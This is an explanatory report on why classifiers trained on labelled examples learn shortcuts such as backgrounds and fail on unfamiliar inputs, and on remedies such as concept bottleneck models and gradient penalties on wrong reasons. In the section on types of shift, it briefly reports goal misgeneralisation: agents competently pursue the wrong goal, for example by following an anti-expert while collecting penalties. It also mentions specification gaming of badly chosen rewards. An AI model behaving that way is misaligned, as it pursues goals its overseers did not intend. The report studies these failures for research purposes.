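# Teaching human concepts and common-sense context to machine-learning systems to prevent failures on unfamiliar inputs

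## Why labelled examples leave behaviour on new inputs undecided

Most machine-learning systems that recognise or predict things learn from labelled examples, such as photographs with the names of the animals in them or X-rays with diagnoses. Such a system can get nearly every example right and still fail badly on slightly different kinds of input, often ones a person would handle easily. Researchers have therefore proposed giving these systems more of the concepts people use to sort the world, the reasons behind people's answers, and the assumptions nobody thinks to write down.

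### How training picks a rule

In supervised learning, a developer collects inputs, labels each with the right answer, and picks a family of functions that could map inputs to labels. With a neural network, this family is enormous because every setting of its millions or billions of adjustable numbers is a different function. Training starts from a random setting and changes the numbers step by step to lower the average error on the examples. The developer then tests the result on examples held back at random from the same collection.

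This procedure does not specify how the function should arrive at its answers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the consequence in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy task, training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules therefore classified the pictures correctly: going by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. The network learned to go by position, and it did no better than guessing once position no longer indicated the answer. A person would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over the other two.

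The usual example in this literature is telling cows from camels in photographs. If 95% of the cows are on grass and 95% of the camels are on sand, the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is 95% accurate, even though it doesn't use the animal's appearance at all. If the backgrounds are swapped, so that 95% of the cows are on sand and 95% of the camels are on grass, the same rule is 5% accurate. A rule based on the animal's shape is 100% accurate in both cases.

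Training may not produce the shape rule, even though that rule scores 100% on the training photographs and the background rule scores only 95%. A large network can also reach 100% by using the background and memorising the 50 exceptions. It would then score about 95% on held-back photographs and about 5% after the reversal.

Labelled examples do not determine the rule, a problem called underdetermination. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain it with a standard model of epidemics, in which β is the rate at which a disease spreads and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 4 and another with β = 0.35 and D = 10 both start out growing at 0.25 a day, so fitting the early counts more carefully cannot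 tell them apart. Yet by the model's equations, the first peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once and the second with about 36%.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in ordinary image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of a widely used network, ResNet-50, on the same labelled photographs, changing only the random numbers used to start training. On photographs held back from training, the copies performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

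It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of input changes from real applications, supplies training data from several sources for each task. Leaving out two tasks with small test groups, the spread between runs was 2.6 points on changed inputs and 2.0 on familiar ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports several changes under which accuracy on familiar and changed inputs rises and falls together, along with clear counterexamples, and calls the evidence for underspecification in computer vision "nuanced". Labelled examples do leave behaviour on new inputs undecided, but how much this affects results depends on what changes and how varied the training data were.

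### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a model's training data and those it receives later. An input of a kind that was absent or rare in training is out-of-distribution (OOD), while other inputs are in-distribution. Four types of shift are common, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

The cow and camel case involves a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general, such as the link between grass and cows. A shortcut is a rule that relies on such a correlation. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) formalises this by splitting each input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the label, the core part has the same distribution in training and in later use, while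 the distribution of the spurious part changes. A well-known real example is a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on those from new ones. As Geirhos and colleagues recount, it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and its predictions relied largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

Blur, pixelation and falling snow make an animal and its surroundings harder to see without changing either. The usual pairing of cow and grass remains, and a model that has learned to ignore grass may still fail on a blurred cow.

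A new kind of object raises a different problem. If a classifier can only answer "cow" or "camel", both answers are wrong for a picture of a llama. It should flag the picture as unfamiliar, but the labelled examples didn't train it to do that.

The remaining kind of case involves agents, which are systems that act in pursuit of a reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it shared its world with an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. The researchers then swapped in an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that one too, steering round obstacles and collecting penalty after penalty, although its inputs included its own score. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure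 of capability. Following the anti-expert is an example of goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new setting even though training rewarded the right behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another case, in which an agent trained to reach a coin runs to the wrong place once the coin has moved. Goal misgeneralisation is usually worse than a failure of capability, because an agent that does nothing scores about zero, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal can do much harm.

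The reward was correct throughout, which distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming. In specification gaming, as Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a system exploits a badly chosen reward. Here, "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in order" earned the same reward in training, just as "grass" and "cow-shaped" mostly went with the same label in the cow example.

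### Average and worst-group accuracy

A single accuracy figure can hide all this. Sort the 1,000 photographs into four groups by animal and background, and the two rules look like this:

| Rule | Cows on grass (475) | Cows on sand (25) | Camels on sand (475) | Camels on grass (25) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Animal's shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

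Average accuracy counts every example equally, so large groups dominate it. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured both in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using a network that judged hair colour in celebrity photographs, with gender as the misleading cue. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. The network was right on 94.8% of test pictures overall but only 41.1% of those in the worst group, despite near-perfect accuracy on every group in training. Training it to lower the worst group's error, and stopping before it could fit every example, raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3%.

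That large gain already depends on a little human input, since somebody had to suspect that gender might mislead the model and label the pictures by gender. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows that the method can fail when the groups mix exceptions with ordinary cases. In practice, the groups are often unknown. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that held-back data usually contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, and may contain too few exceptions to choose reliably between models.

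Models with far broader training still show the gap. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports that SigLIP 2, a model trained on images paired with text, averages 72.4% on bird photographs with swapped backgrounds and 50.9% on the worst group. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 124 questions about real images that GPT-4o got wrong because of a misleading cue, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene. All 15 models tested, the newest from 2025, scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. The researchers kept only questions whose cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points on synthetic pictures, so the low scores of these three mean little. The other 12 models were not used to select questions and also did worse than guessing, though newer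 models have since replaced all 15.

### Why training tends towards shortcuts

When many rules fit the labelled examples, training is less likely to find the intended rule than one might expect, for several reasons.

One is simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The cost of a rule in bits is then

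cost = L + N × d

where L is the length of the rule itself, N the number of examples and d the extra bits per example needed to make up for its errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the background rule takes 100 bits and the shape rule 2,000. A rule that is right 95% of the time costs about 0.29 bits per photograph in corrections, and a perfect rule costs none. With 1,000 photographs the background rule comes to some 390 bits and wins easily. The shape rule becomes cheaper only beyond about 6,600 photographs, or about 23,500 if the pairing holds 99% of the time.

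Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. Their networks switched from one feature to another at dataset sizes close to those predicted (a correlation of 0.976). More data did not always help, because past a certain dataset size the networks switched from the digit's shape to watermarks that were harder to memorise but predicted the label better. The images were small and artificial, and features in real data are rarely so easy to separate.

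Simplicity does not fully explain shortcuts, because they also appear where the right rule is just as simple and never wrong. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found two mechanisms for this in linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. One arises during training. Suppose shape and background are both coded as +1 for cow and −1 for camel, and the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs. At the first training step every photograph has equal influence, so the weights for shape and background grow in the ratio 1 to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The classifier therefore begins by relying on the background nine-tenths as much as on the animal's shape. Later steps would undo this, but each photograph has less influence as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct answer, and the background's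 share shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. To check the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the typical examples in a dataset until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks then relied more on the spurious feature, even though the copies added no information.

The other mechanism is geometric. Separating a large set of photographs by shape takes larger weights than separating a small one, presumably because a larger set includes more awkward cases. A classifier that uses the background to classify the 950 typical photographs needs shape only for the other 50, so it can use smaller weights. Long training drifts towards the smallest weights that separate the classes with a fixed margin. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that the preference for shortcuts persists after controlling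 for that margin, so this drift is not the only major cause either.

Training settings unrelated to the labels also affect which features a model relies on. Barsbey and colleagues found that models trained in larger steps relied less on spurious features. A theoretical analysis, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), concludes that computing each step from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while using small random batches favours the core features. Engineers usually choose such settings for speed or stability.

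### The proposal

D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists use outside knowledge to settle what early case counts leave undecided. Knowing how the virus behaves in patients helps them estimate the duration of infection, D, and knowing how often people meet helps them estimate the transmission rate, β. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses the term "underspecification gap" for what is missing in machine learning, the difference between the information in a dataset and the information required to perform as desired.

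More varied labelled examples can partly solve this problem. Yang and colleagues trained one model on pictures with misleading cues and raised its accuracy on cues it had not seen from 35.2% to 78.4%, though it then did worse on ordinary questions. But someone has to find or foresee the variations to include. This report examines a proposal to get the missing information directly from people, by teaching a model both the right answers and the concepts and common-sense context behind them.

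A concept here is a category or property that people use to describe and reason about a case, such as "hump", "bone spur" or "harm". Common-sense context is the background assumptions a person brings to a case without stating them, for example that a cow is still a cow on a beach, or that a metal token on an X-ray is not part of the patient's lungs.

The human input takes four forms. Concept labels record whether a concept is present in an example, so an annotator marks "hump" as well as "camel". In corrections of reasons, a person looks at what drove the model's answer and marks irrelevant features, such as the grass. Some of the methods Delzer and Bender review then penalise the model for relying on the marked regions. Similarity judgements come from asking people which pictures belong together, and most people would group a cow on a beach with a cow in a field rather than with a camel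 on a beach. Written explanations give the reason in words, and range from one sentence about a photograph to a long document on how an AI system should behave and why.

Each form rules out some of the functions that the answers alone leave open, but it may rule out only a few. In the 1,000 photographs, sand predicts "hump" exactly as well as it predicts "camel", so a model could use sand as a shortcut to the concept label as well as to the answer.

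## Labelling concepts as well as answers

The most direct way to teach a model human concepts is to train it on concept labels, so that it learns to predict attributes such as "hump" as well as the answer "camel".

Supporters of concept labels think people's concepts carry information that a single dataset lacks. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, argue that people have met a very wide range of situations, so their concepts are unlikely to reflect the quirks of one set of photographs. For some tasks, concepts define the answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that radiologists grade arthritis of the knee by signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, so a model that detects those signs has most of what it needs. A concept also applies to many classes, so photographs of crows, blackbirds and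 cormorants all help to teach "black wing". Because the concepts have names, a doctor or a birdwatcher can check them one by one.

The idea is older than today's neural networks. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues used attributes of this kind to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues used them to identify animals that never appeared in the training pictures. A system that has learned "striped" and "hooved" from other animals needs only a list of a zebra's attributes to recognise one. Networks that predicted answers directly from pixels soon became more accurate, and according to Koh and colleagues, attributes were then used mainly in tasks with very few examples. They revived the approach for ordinary classification, using modern networks.

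### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer in two steps:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function g turns the input x into k numbers, one for each named concept, and f turns those numbers into the answer ŷ. Since f never receives x itself, all the information it uses has to pass through the concept layer. To turn an ordinary network into this kind of model, a developer resizes one layer to k units and adds a penalty for any difference between those units' values and the concept labels, which the model needs only during training. In the knee X-ray version, g estimates ten signs of arthritis and f converts those estimates into a severity grade.

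Each training example consists of an input x, its concept labels c and its answer y. Write L_C for the penalty on wrong concepts and L_Y for the penalty on wrong answers. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two functions:

- The independent scheme fits g to minimise the sum of L_C(g(x), c), and separately fits f to minimise the sum of L_Y(f(c), y). Here f learns from the true concepts, although in use it receives g's estimates.
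- The sequential scheme fits g in the same way, then fits f to minimise the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so f can adapt to g's typical mistakes.
- The joint scheme fits both at once, minimising the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c).

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes wrong concepts. As it approaches zero, the joint scheme becomes ordinary training, and as it grows very large, the joint scheme approaches the sequential one. In between, training can improve the answers by shifting the predicted concepts slightly away from their labels, but this also encourages leakage, in which information about the answer passes through the concept layer without being part of the named concepts.

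The design allows concept interventions. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change that one number, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. On a grading scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent scheme did best when all ten were corrected, as one would expect, because its f had been trained on the recorded labels. In a joint model with too small a λ, corrections made the grades slightly worse, because the model's numbers no longer corresponded closely to the concepts they were named after.

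Interventions could be especially useful on unfamiliar inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that once a user had corrected every concept, a plain bottleneck was as accurate on degraded photographs as on clean ones. This only helps if someone is available to make the corrections and can still recognise the concepts in the picture.

### Birds on new backgrounds

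Koh and colleagues tested whether concept labels protect a model when nobody intervenes. They built a dataset called TravelingBirds from CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and used 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape as concepts. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, each species had its own randomly chosen type of background, so all black-billed cuckoos, for example, appeared on forest paths. In the test images, they shuffled the backgrounds between species, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops instead.

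It is a harsher version of the cow and camel problem because the background always predicted the species in training but was misleading in the test.

| Model | Species error, unaltered photographs | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, unaltered photographs | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
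| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The joint bottleneck's error rate was 14.5 percentage points lower than the standard model's on the new backgrounds, but 2.4 points higher on ordinary photographs. The gain on new backgrounds is substantial, though the model still misidentified almost half the birds there. The figures for ordinary photographs come from separate models trained on the original pictures, so the cutting and pasting may account for some of the increase in errors on the new backgrounds.

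Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that species share concepts. Many species have black wings, and each species has its own background, so "black wing" appears against many backgrounds and correlates only weakly with any one of them. Every concept was shared in this way because they kept only attributes present in at least ten species.

Sharing concepts across species weakens the background shortcut but doesn't remove it. The researchers gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels, so in training the background still predicted every concept perfectly. A model could learn to identify "black wing" from a list of ten or more kinds of place. That rule is longer than "forest path means cuckoo", and probably longer than a rule about the wing itself. If training favours short rules, as the work of Marty and colleagues on simplicity indicates, the labels would make a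 model less likely to learn the shortcut but wouldn't prevent it, so one would expect a partial improvement.

A concept error of about 7% is consistent with a species error of 48%, because 7% of 112 concepts is about eight wrong attributes per photograph, compared with three or four on unaltered pictures. Similar species share most of their attributes, so eight mistakes can easily lead a model to confuse one with another. Most attributes are also absent from most species, so a model can keep its average concept error low largely by correctly predicting which attributes are absent.

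The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the labels and how much from the bottleneck. A network that learned to predict the concepts as an extra task, but could still use the rest of the image for its answer, had the lowest error on unaltered photographs, at 16.2%. Koh and colleagues reported no TravelingBirds result for that network. They describe the test as a toy experiment and say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

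Later tests showed smaller gains. In *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023) assigned each bird species a background colour, which appeared in 80% of its training photographs and 30% of its test photographs. The standard model's accuracy fell from 86.9% on familiar pairings to 27.7% on the test photographs, and the joint bottleneck's fell from 83.6% to 32.9%. Their best design, which adds a second prediction of the species during training and pushes different concepts apart, reached 36.2%. Guessing the species from colour alone would score about 30% on this test, so none of these models had learned to ignore the background.

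They also tried celebrity photographs in which blond hair was associated with women. When the test included more blond men, the standard model scored 76.3% and the joint bottleneck 80.1%. The independent and sequential bottlenecks scored 76.2% and 76.1%, so their concept labels gave no protection.

### Why fewer examples can be enough

Koh and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough to work through by hand. An input consists of d numbers. Each of k concepts is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise with variance σ_C², and the target is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². A model's excess error is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor.

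A standard model has to estimate d weights from targets that contain both kinds of noise. With a large number n of examples, its excess error is about d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n. An independent bottleneck estimates only k weights from the noisy targets. It learns the other weights, those leading from the input to the concepts, from the concept labels, which contain only the concept noise. Its excess error is therefore at most about (kσ_Y² + dσ_C²)/n. Dividing one by the other gives the bound

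excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Suppose there are a tenth as many concepts as input numbers, so k/d = 0.1, and the target noise is 1. If the concept noise is 0.1, the bound is (0.1 + 0.1)/1.1, or about 0.18, so the bottleneck has less than a fifth of the standard model's excess error. If the concept noise is also 1, the bound rises to (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55. Concept labels help most when the concepts are few and much less noisy than the targets.

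The knee X-rays seem to fit this description. A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as a standard model trained on all of it. On the birds, the joint bottleneck had only a slight advantage when data were scarce and none when they were plentiful.

However, the bound does not cover distribution shift, because it assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. It also assumes that every relationship is linear and that the concepts contain all the information the input has about the target. Both excess errors shrink towards zero with more examples, but more examples of cuckoos on forest paths would not teach a model about cuckoos in coffee shops.

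### Which concepts help when inputs change

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar developed a theory of how to choose the concepts. They start from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which represents both as lists of numbers. A concept is a direction in the space of those lists, and an image has the concept to the extent that it lies in that direction. According to their theory, a small set of concepts works better when there are few training examples, because the model has less to learn. A larger set works better when there are many, because the main source of error is then whatever the concepts leave out. They found the same pattern in tests on a standard collection of small photographs.

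For spurious correlations, they consider a concept c and misleading features z₁ to z_m, all treated as directions. The size of the resulting bias in the classifier is proportional to

‖(⟨c, z₁⟩, …, ⟨c, z_m⟩)‖

where ⟨c, z⟩ measures how far two directions overlap. The bias disappears only if the concept is at right angles to every misleading feature. "Hump" would therefore be a good concept for telling camels from cows, and "desert animal" a poor one, because its direction would overlap with that of "sand".

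They tested this on cats and dogs, with most of the cats indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, after checking by hand that no concept in the set described the surroundings. The concept-based classifier outperformed one that used CLIP's representation directly, and its advantage grew as the training data became more imbalanced. It also did better in all 12 of their tests on unfamiliar contexts, usually by more than ten points. In one, the training dogs appeared with boats or surfboards and the test dogs with shelves. But the language model GPT-4 proposed the concepts, CLIP scored the images for them, and people only screened the list, so these results support careful choice of concepts more than human labelling.

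*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, using pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds that usually matched the type of bird. Retraining on bird-related concepts alone raised worst-group performance by 0.064 to 0.133, depending on the model and test. Retraining on background concepts alone lowered it by 0.075 to 0.117, while performance on the training groups barely changed. A bottleneck that includes "water" as a concept can still learn to classify birds by their background.

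Choosing only safe concepts may leave out something the model needs. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept a random quarter of the concepts for ordinary bird photographs, the accuracy of a plain bottleneck fell from 71.0% to 56.5%, while a standard network scored about 71% throughout.

In medicine, some missing concepts may be ones that no expert would think to list. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that learned to use a "saber-sheath" windpipe, one narrowed from side to side, as a sign of chronic lung disease. Most clinicians, if asked what a model should look for, would name over-inflated lungs but not the windpipe. The researchers therefore wanted a model that starts from known concepts and can discover unknown ones without also learning shortcuts.

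They illustrate the difficulty with a small example. Let the target be Y = C + U, where C is a known concept and U an unknown one, and let a shortcut S always equal C in training. Any prediction of the form (1 − t)C + U + tS fits the data perfectly, but the version with the smallest weights has t = 0.5, which gives the shortcut half of the weight that belongs to the known concept. A bottleneck that uses only C avoids the shortcut but loses U.

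One of their solutions is to train the bottleneck first and then train an unrestricted model on the remaining error. In the example, that leaves U. The shortcut, S, doesn't help predict U unless the two are related, in which case the second model may still pick up the shortcut. The alternative is to train both parts together, with a heavier penalty on everything outside the known concepts.

Wang and colleagues tested both on the bird photographs, adding visual noise whose strength was correlated with the species. The table shows accuracy when the noise was a reliable clue and when it was gone:

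| Model | Noise present as a clue | Noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Concept bottleneck | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Known and unknown concepts, two stages | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Known and unknown concepts, with penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

Here the plain bottleneck lost no accuracy when the shortcut disappeared, whereas in TravelingBirds it failed on almost half the photographs. Apart from the different kinds of shortcut, a likely reason is that the TravelingBirds model learned its concepts from the same misleading pictures as its answers. Wang and colleagues taught their models concepts using photographs in which noise was unrelated to species, because their method assumes that the shortcut does not affect the known concepts. The difference suggests labelling concepts on a separate and more varied set of photographs where possible. When Wang and colleagues deliberately trained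 the concepts on biased pictures, their methods still outperformed the other models until the bias became extreme.

The method also assumes that the shortcut adds no useful information once the concepts are known. The researchers broke that assumption in a test of detecting fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Every model's performance changed considerably when they reversed the correlation, although the version with the penalty did best overall. The "concepts" in that test were the internal features of a network trained to detect enlarged hearts, so nobody had labelled them individually.

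Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reran TravelingBirds in 2025 with the human concept labels and a wider range of models. When the set of concepts was complete, plain bottlenecks were more accurate on the shuffled backgrounds than MixCEM, the researchers' own design, which lets extra information through when the model is confident about a concept. MixCEM did better than every other model when the set was incomplete. The researchers suggest that a plain bottleneck represents a concept the same way in every photograph, so the background has less influence. That cannot be the whole explanation, because one design with an open side channel also beat MixCEM when the concepts were complete. The advantage of a strict bottleneck seems to depend on having nearly all the concepts the task requires.

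### What the labels cost

Labelling every concept in every example takes a lot of work. The bird collection has 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or almost 3.7 million judgements, compared with one species name per photograph. Each photograph's attributes came from a single non-expert crowdworker, and Koh and colleagues note that one worker might call a belly red where another would call it reddish-brown. They settled such disagreements by majority vote within each species, so if most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every crow received it. After they dropped the rarer attributes, 112 labels remained for each of 200 species, or 22,400 facts, about as many as a field guide might supply.

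Labels for whole species take little work to produce, but they can teach a model to predict concepts from the wrong part of the bird. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that species-level labels match the original annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Legs may be hidden in a photograph, for example, or males and females may differ in plumage. A model that recognises the species can also predict every species-level label correctly without looking for the concepts themselves. To see where concept predictions came from, the researchers trained a model that scores each concept from one small patch of the image. With species-level labels, it located head concepts correctly 4.4 times as often as body concepts, because the head identifies the species well and the model used it as evidence for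 wings and tails. With labels for individual photographs, the ratio fell to 1.3.

Even with those more faithful labels, the best classifier Saralajew and colleagues tried named the right species only 37.5% of the time when given nothing but each photograph's annotated attributes, far below the 70% or more commonly reported for bottleneck models on these birds. The annotations are noisy and omit some visible detail, but much of the usual accuracy must come from something other than the labelled concepts. High concept accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the concepts people meant. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, found that models with high concept accuracy can still base their predictions on the wrong parts of the image. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) likewise reports that such models can draw on fragmented evidence for a concept, and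 that those with better organised evidence are less sensitive to irrelevant context.

Expert labels are harder to collect. In the knee study, a single radiologist assessed most of the signs, and only for patients who had shown arthritis in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues had to assume that the signs were absent in everyone else, and they discarded eight of the 18 signs as too rare to learn. They argue that the expense can still be worthwhile in medicine. A doctor who is already examining an X-ray can add a few labels at little extra cost, while a new X-ray requires another patient and another procedure.

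Many developers now use a model such as CLIP to produce the concept labels instead. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes such labels as noisy and often only partly available, and includes tests with as few as 3% of them. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou left automatic labelling out of their comparison because it introduces the labelling model's biases. If that model has learned to associate humps with sand, a model trained on its labels will learn the same shortcut.

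## Correcting a model's reasons

A model trained on concept labels learns to recognise those concepts, but the labels don't specify which ones should affect its answer, so it may still use "water" to identify waterbirds. Explanation feedback addresses this more directly by having a person review the reasons behind a model's answer and correct them as well as the answer.

Correcting a model's reasons is most necessary when its answers are already right. If a model labels a cow correctly because of the grass, another "cow" label only confirms its reliance on the grass, whereas telling it to ignore the grass rules out every function in which the grass matters. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) describe a hospital model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of readmission. It rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. They are actually at greater risk, but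 those in the records had done better because hospitals had given them better care. More records of the same kind would have supported the same rule, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the estimate could have recognised the mistake.

People may also find this kind of teaching easier. Lee, Lam and colleagues argue in *Clarify* (2024) that much of what people know about recognising things is tacit, so they are often better at pointing out an error than at stating the rule they follow.

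### A penalty on the wrong reasons

Correcting a model's reasons requires some way to measure them. Ross and colleagues use the input gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as each number in the input changes. If slightly brightening one pixel would greatly change the probability of "cow", the gradient at that pixel is large. Gradients are one way to produce an attribution map, a set of scores that estimate how much each part of an input influenced the output.

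A person marks the parts that should not matter. Let A_nd be 1 if input number d is irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where yₙₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and the θᵢ are the model's adjustable numbers. The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and the last is a common penalty on large weights. The middle term is the new one, and it grows when a marked input can change the output.

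For example, a classifier might tell cows from camels using two features, the animal's shape x₁ and the background x₂, each coded as +1 if typical of cows and −1 if typical of camels. It computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives "cow" the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If every training cow is on grass and every training camel is on sand, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects its answers on the training images, so a classifier that relies on shape can fit the labels as well as one that relies on background.

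Now a person marks the background as irrelevant. With two classes, the sum inside the middle term is log p + log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to x₂ is w₂(1 − 2p). Each photograph therefore adds w₂²(1 − 2p)² to the penalty, before multiplication by λ₁. Three settings of the weights compare as follows:

| Weights (shape, background) | Penalty for wrong answers, per photograph | Penalty for wrong reasons, per photograph | Sum of squared weights | Probability of "cow" for a cow on sand |
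|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | 0.018 | 14.9 | 16 | 2% |
| 2, 2 | 0.018 | 3.7 | 8 | 50% |
| 4, 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 16 | 98% |

All three fit the labels equally well. The penalty on large weights favours the middle row, which gives no clear prediction for a cow on sand. With a large enough λ₁, the new term favours the shape rule instead, even though the training data contain no cows on sand.

Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because a confident model may properly have small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They penalise the marked inputs instead of deleting them because people may mark them imprecisely. However, the method can only teach a model to ignore an input. It could have made the hospital model disregard asthma, but a doctor would have wanted asthma to raise the estimated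 risk.

One test of the method used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training pictures and 55% of the test pictures. A network trained with the squares marked as irrelevant matched the 96% that an ordinary network scores on digits without squares.

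People may need to mark only a small share of the training data. Ross and colleagues trained a network on tiny coloured pictures that either of two rules could classify perfectly, and it always learned the same rule. They could make it switch to the other by marking about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, and 50 were enough if every training step included marked examples.

λ₁ is hard to tune on held-back data, because that data would contain the same misleading squares. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the loss's first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is much larger, the labels have almost no effect on training and the network does no better than guessing.

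They also propose a version for cases where nobody knows the right reasons. It trains one model, identifies the inputs that model relied on most, trains a second model to avoid them, and so on. An expert then chooses among models that are about equally accurate for different reasons. In the digit experiment, the second model avoided the grey squares, though a later one began using them again.

### Explain, correct, retrain

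In explanatory interactive learning, a person marks irrelevant inputs while watching how the model behaves. Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting published early work on this in 2019, and Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, developed it with them. Each round has three steps:

1. The system selects an unlabelled example, predicts its label and produces an attribution map.
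2. The person checks both. If the answer is wrong, they supply the right one. If the answer is right but the map highlights something irrelevant, they mark that part.
3. The system adds the corrections to the training data and retrains the model.

Schramowski and colleagues most want to catch right answers given for wrong reasons, because a model would learn little from ordinary interactive labelling in these cases. They use the person's marks either to apply a version of the gradient penalty or to make counterexamples, which are copies of the picture with the marked part randomised and the label unchanged. Counterexamples work with any type of model because they don't require gradients.

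On small pictures of clothing with misleading pixels, the uncorrected network scored 48% on the test. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. A program simulated the user and marked every misleading pixel without error, so real users would probably achieve less.

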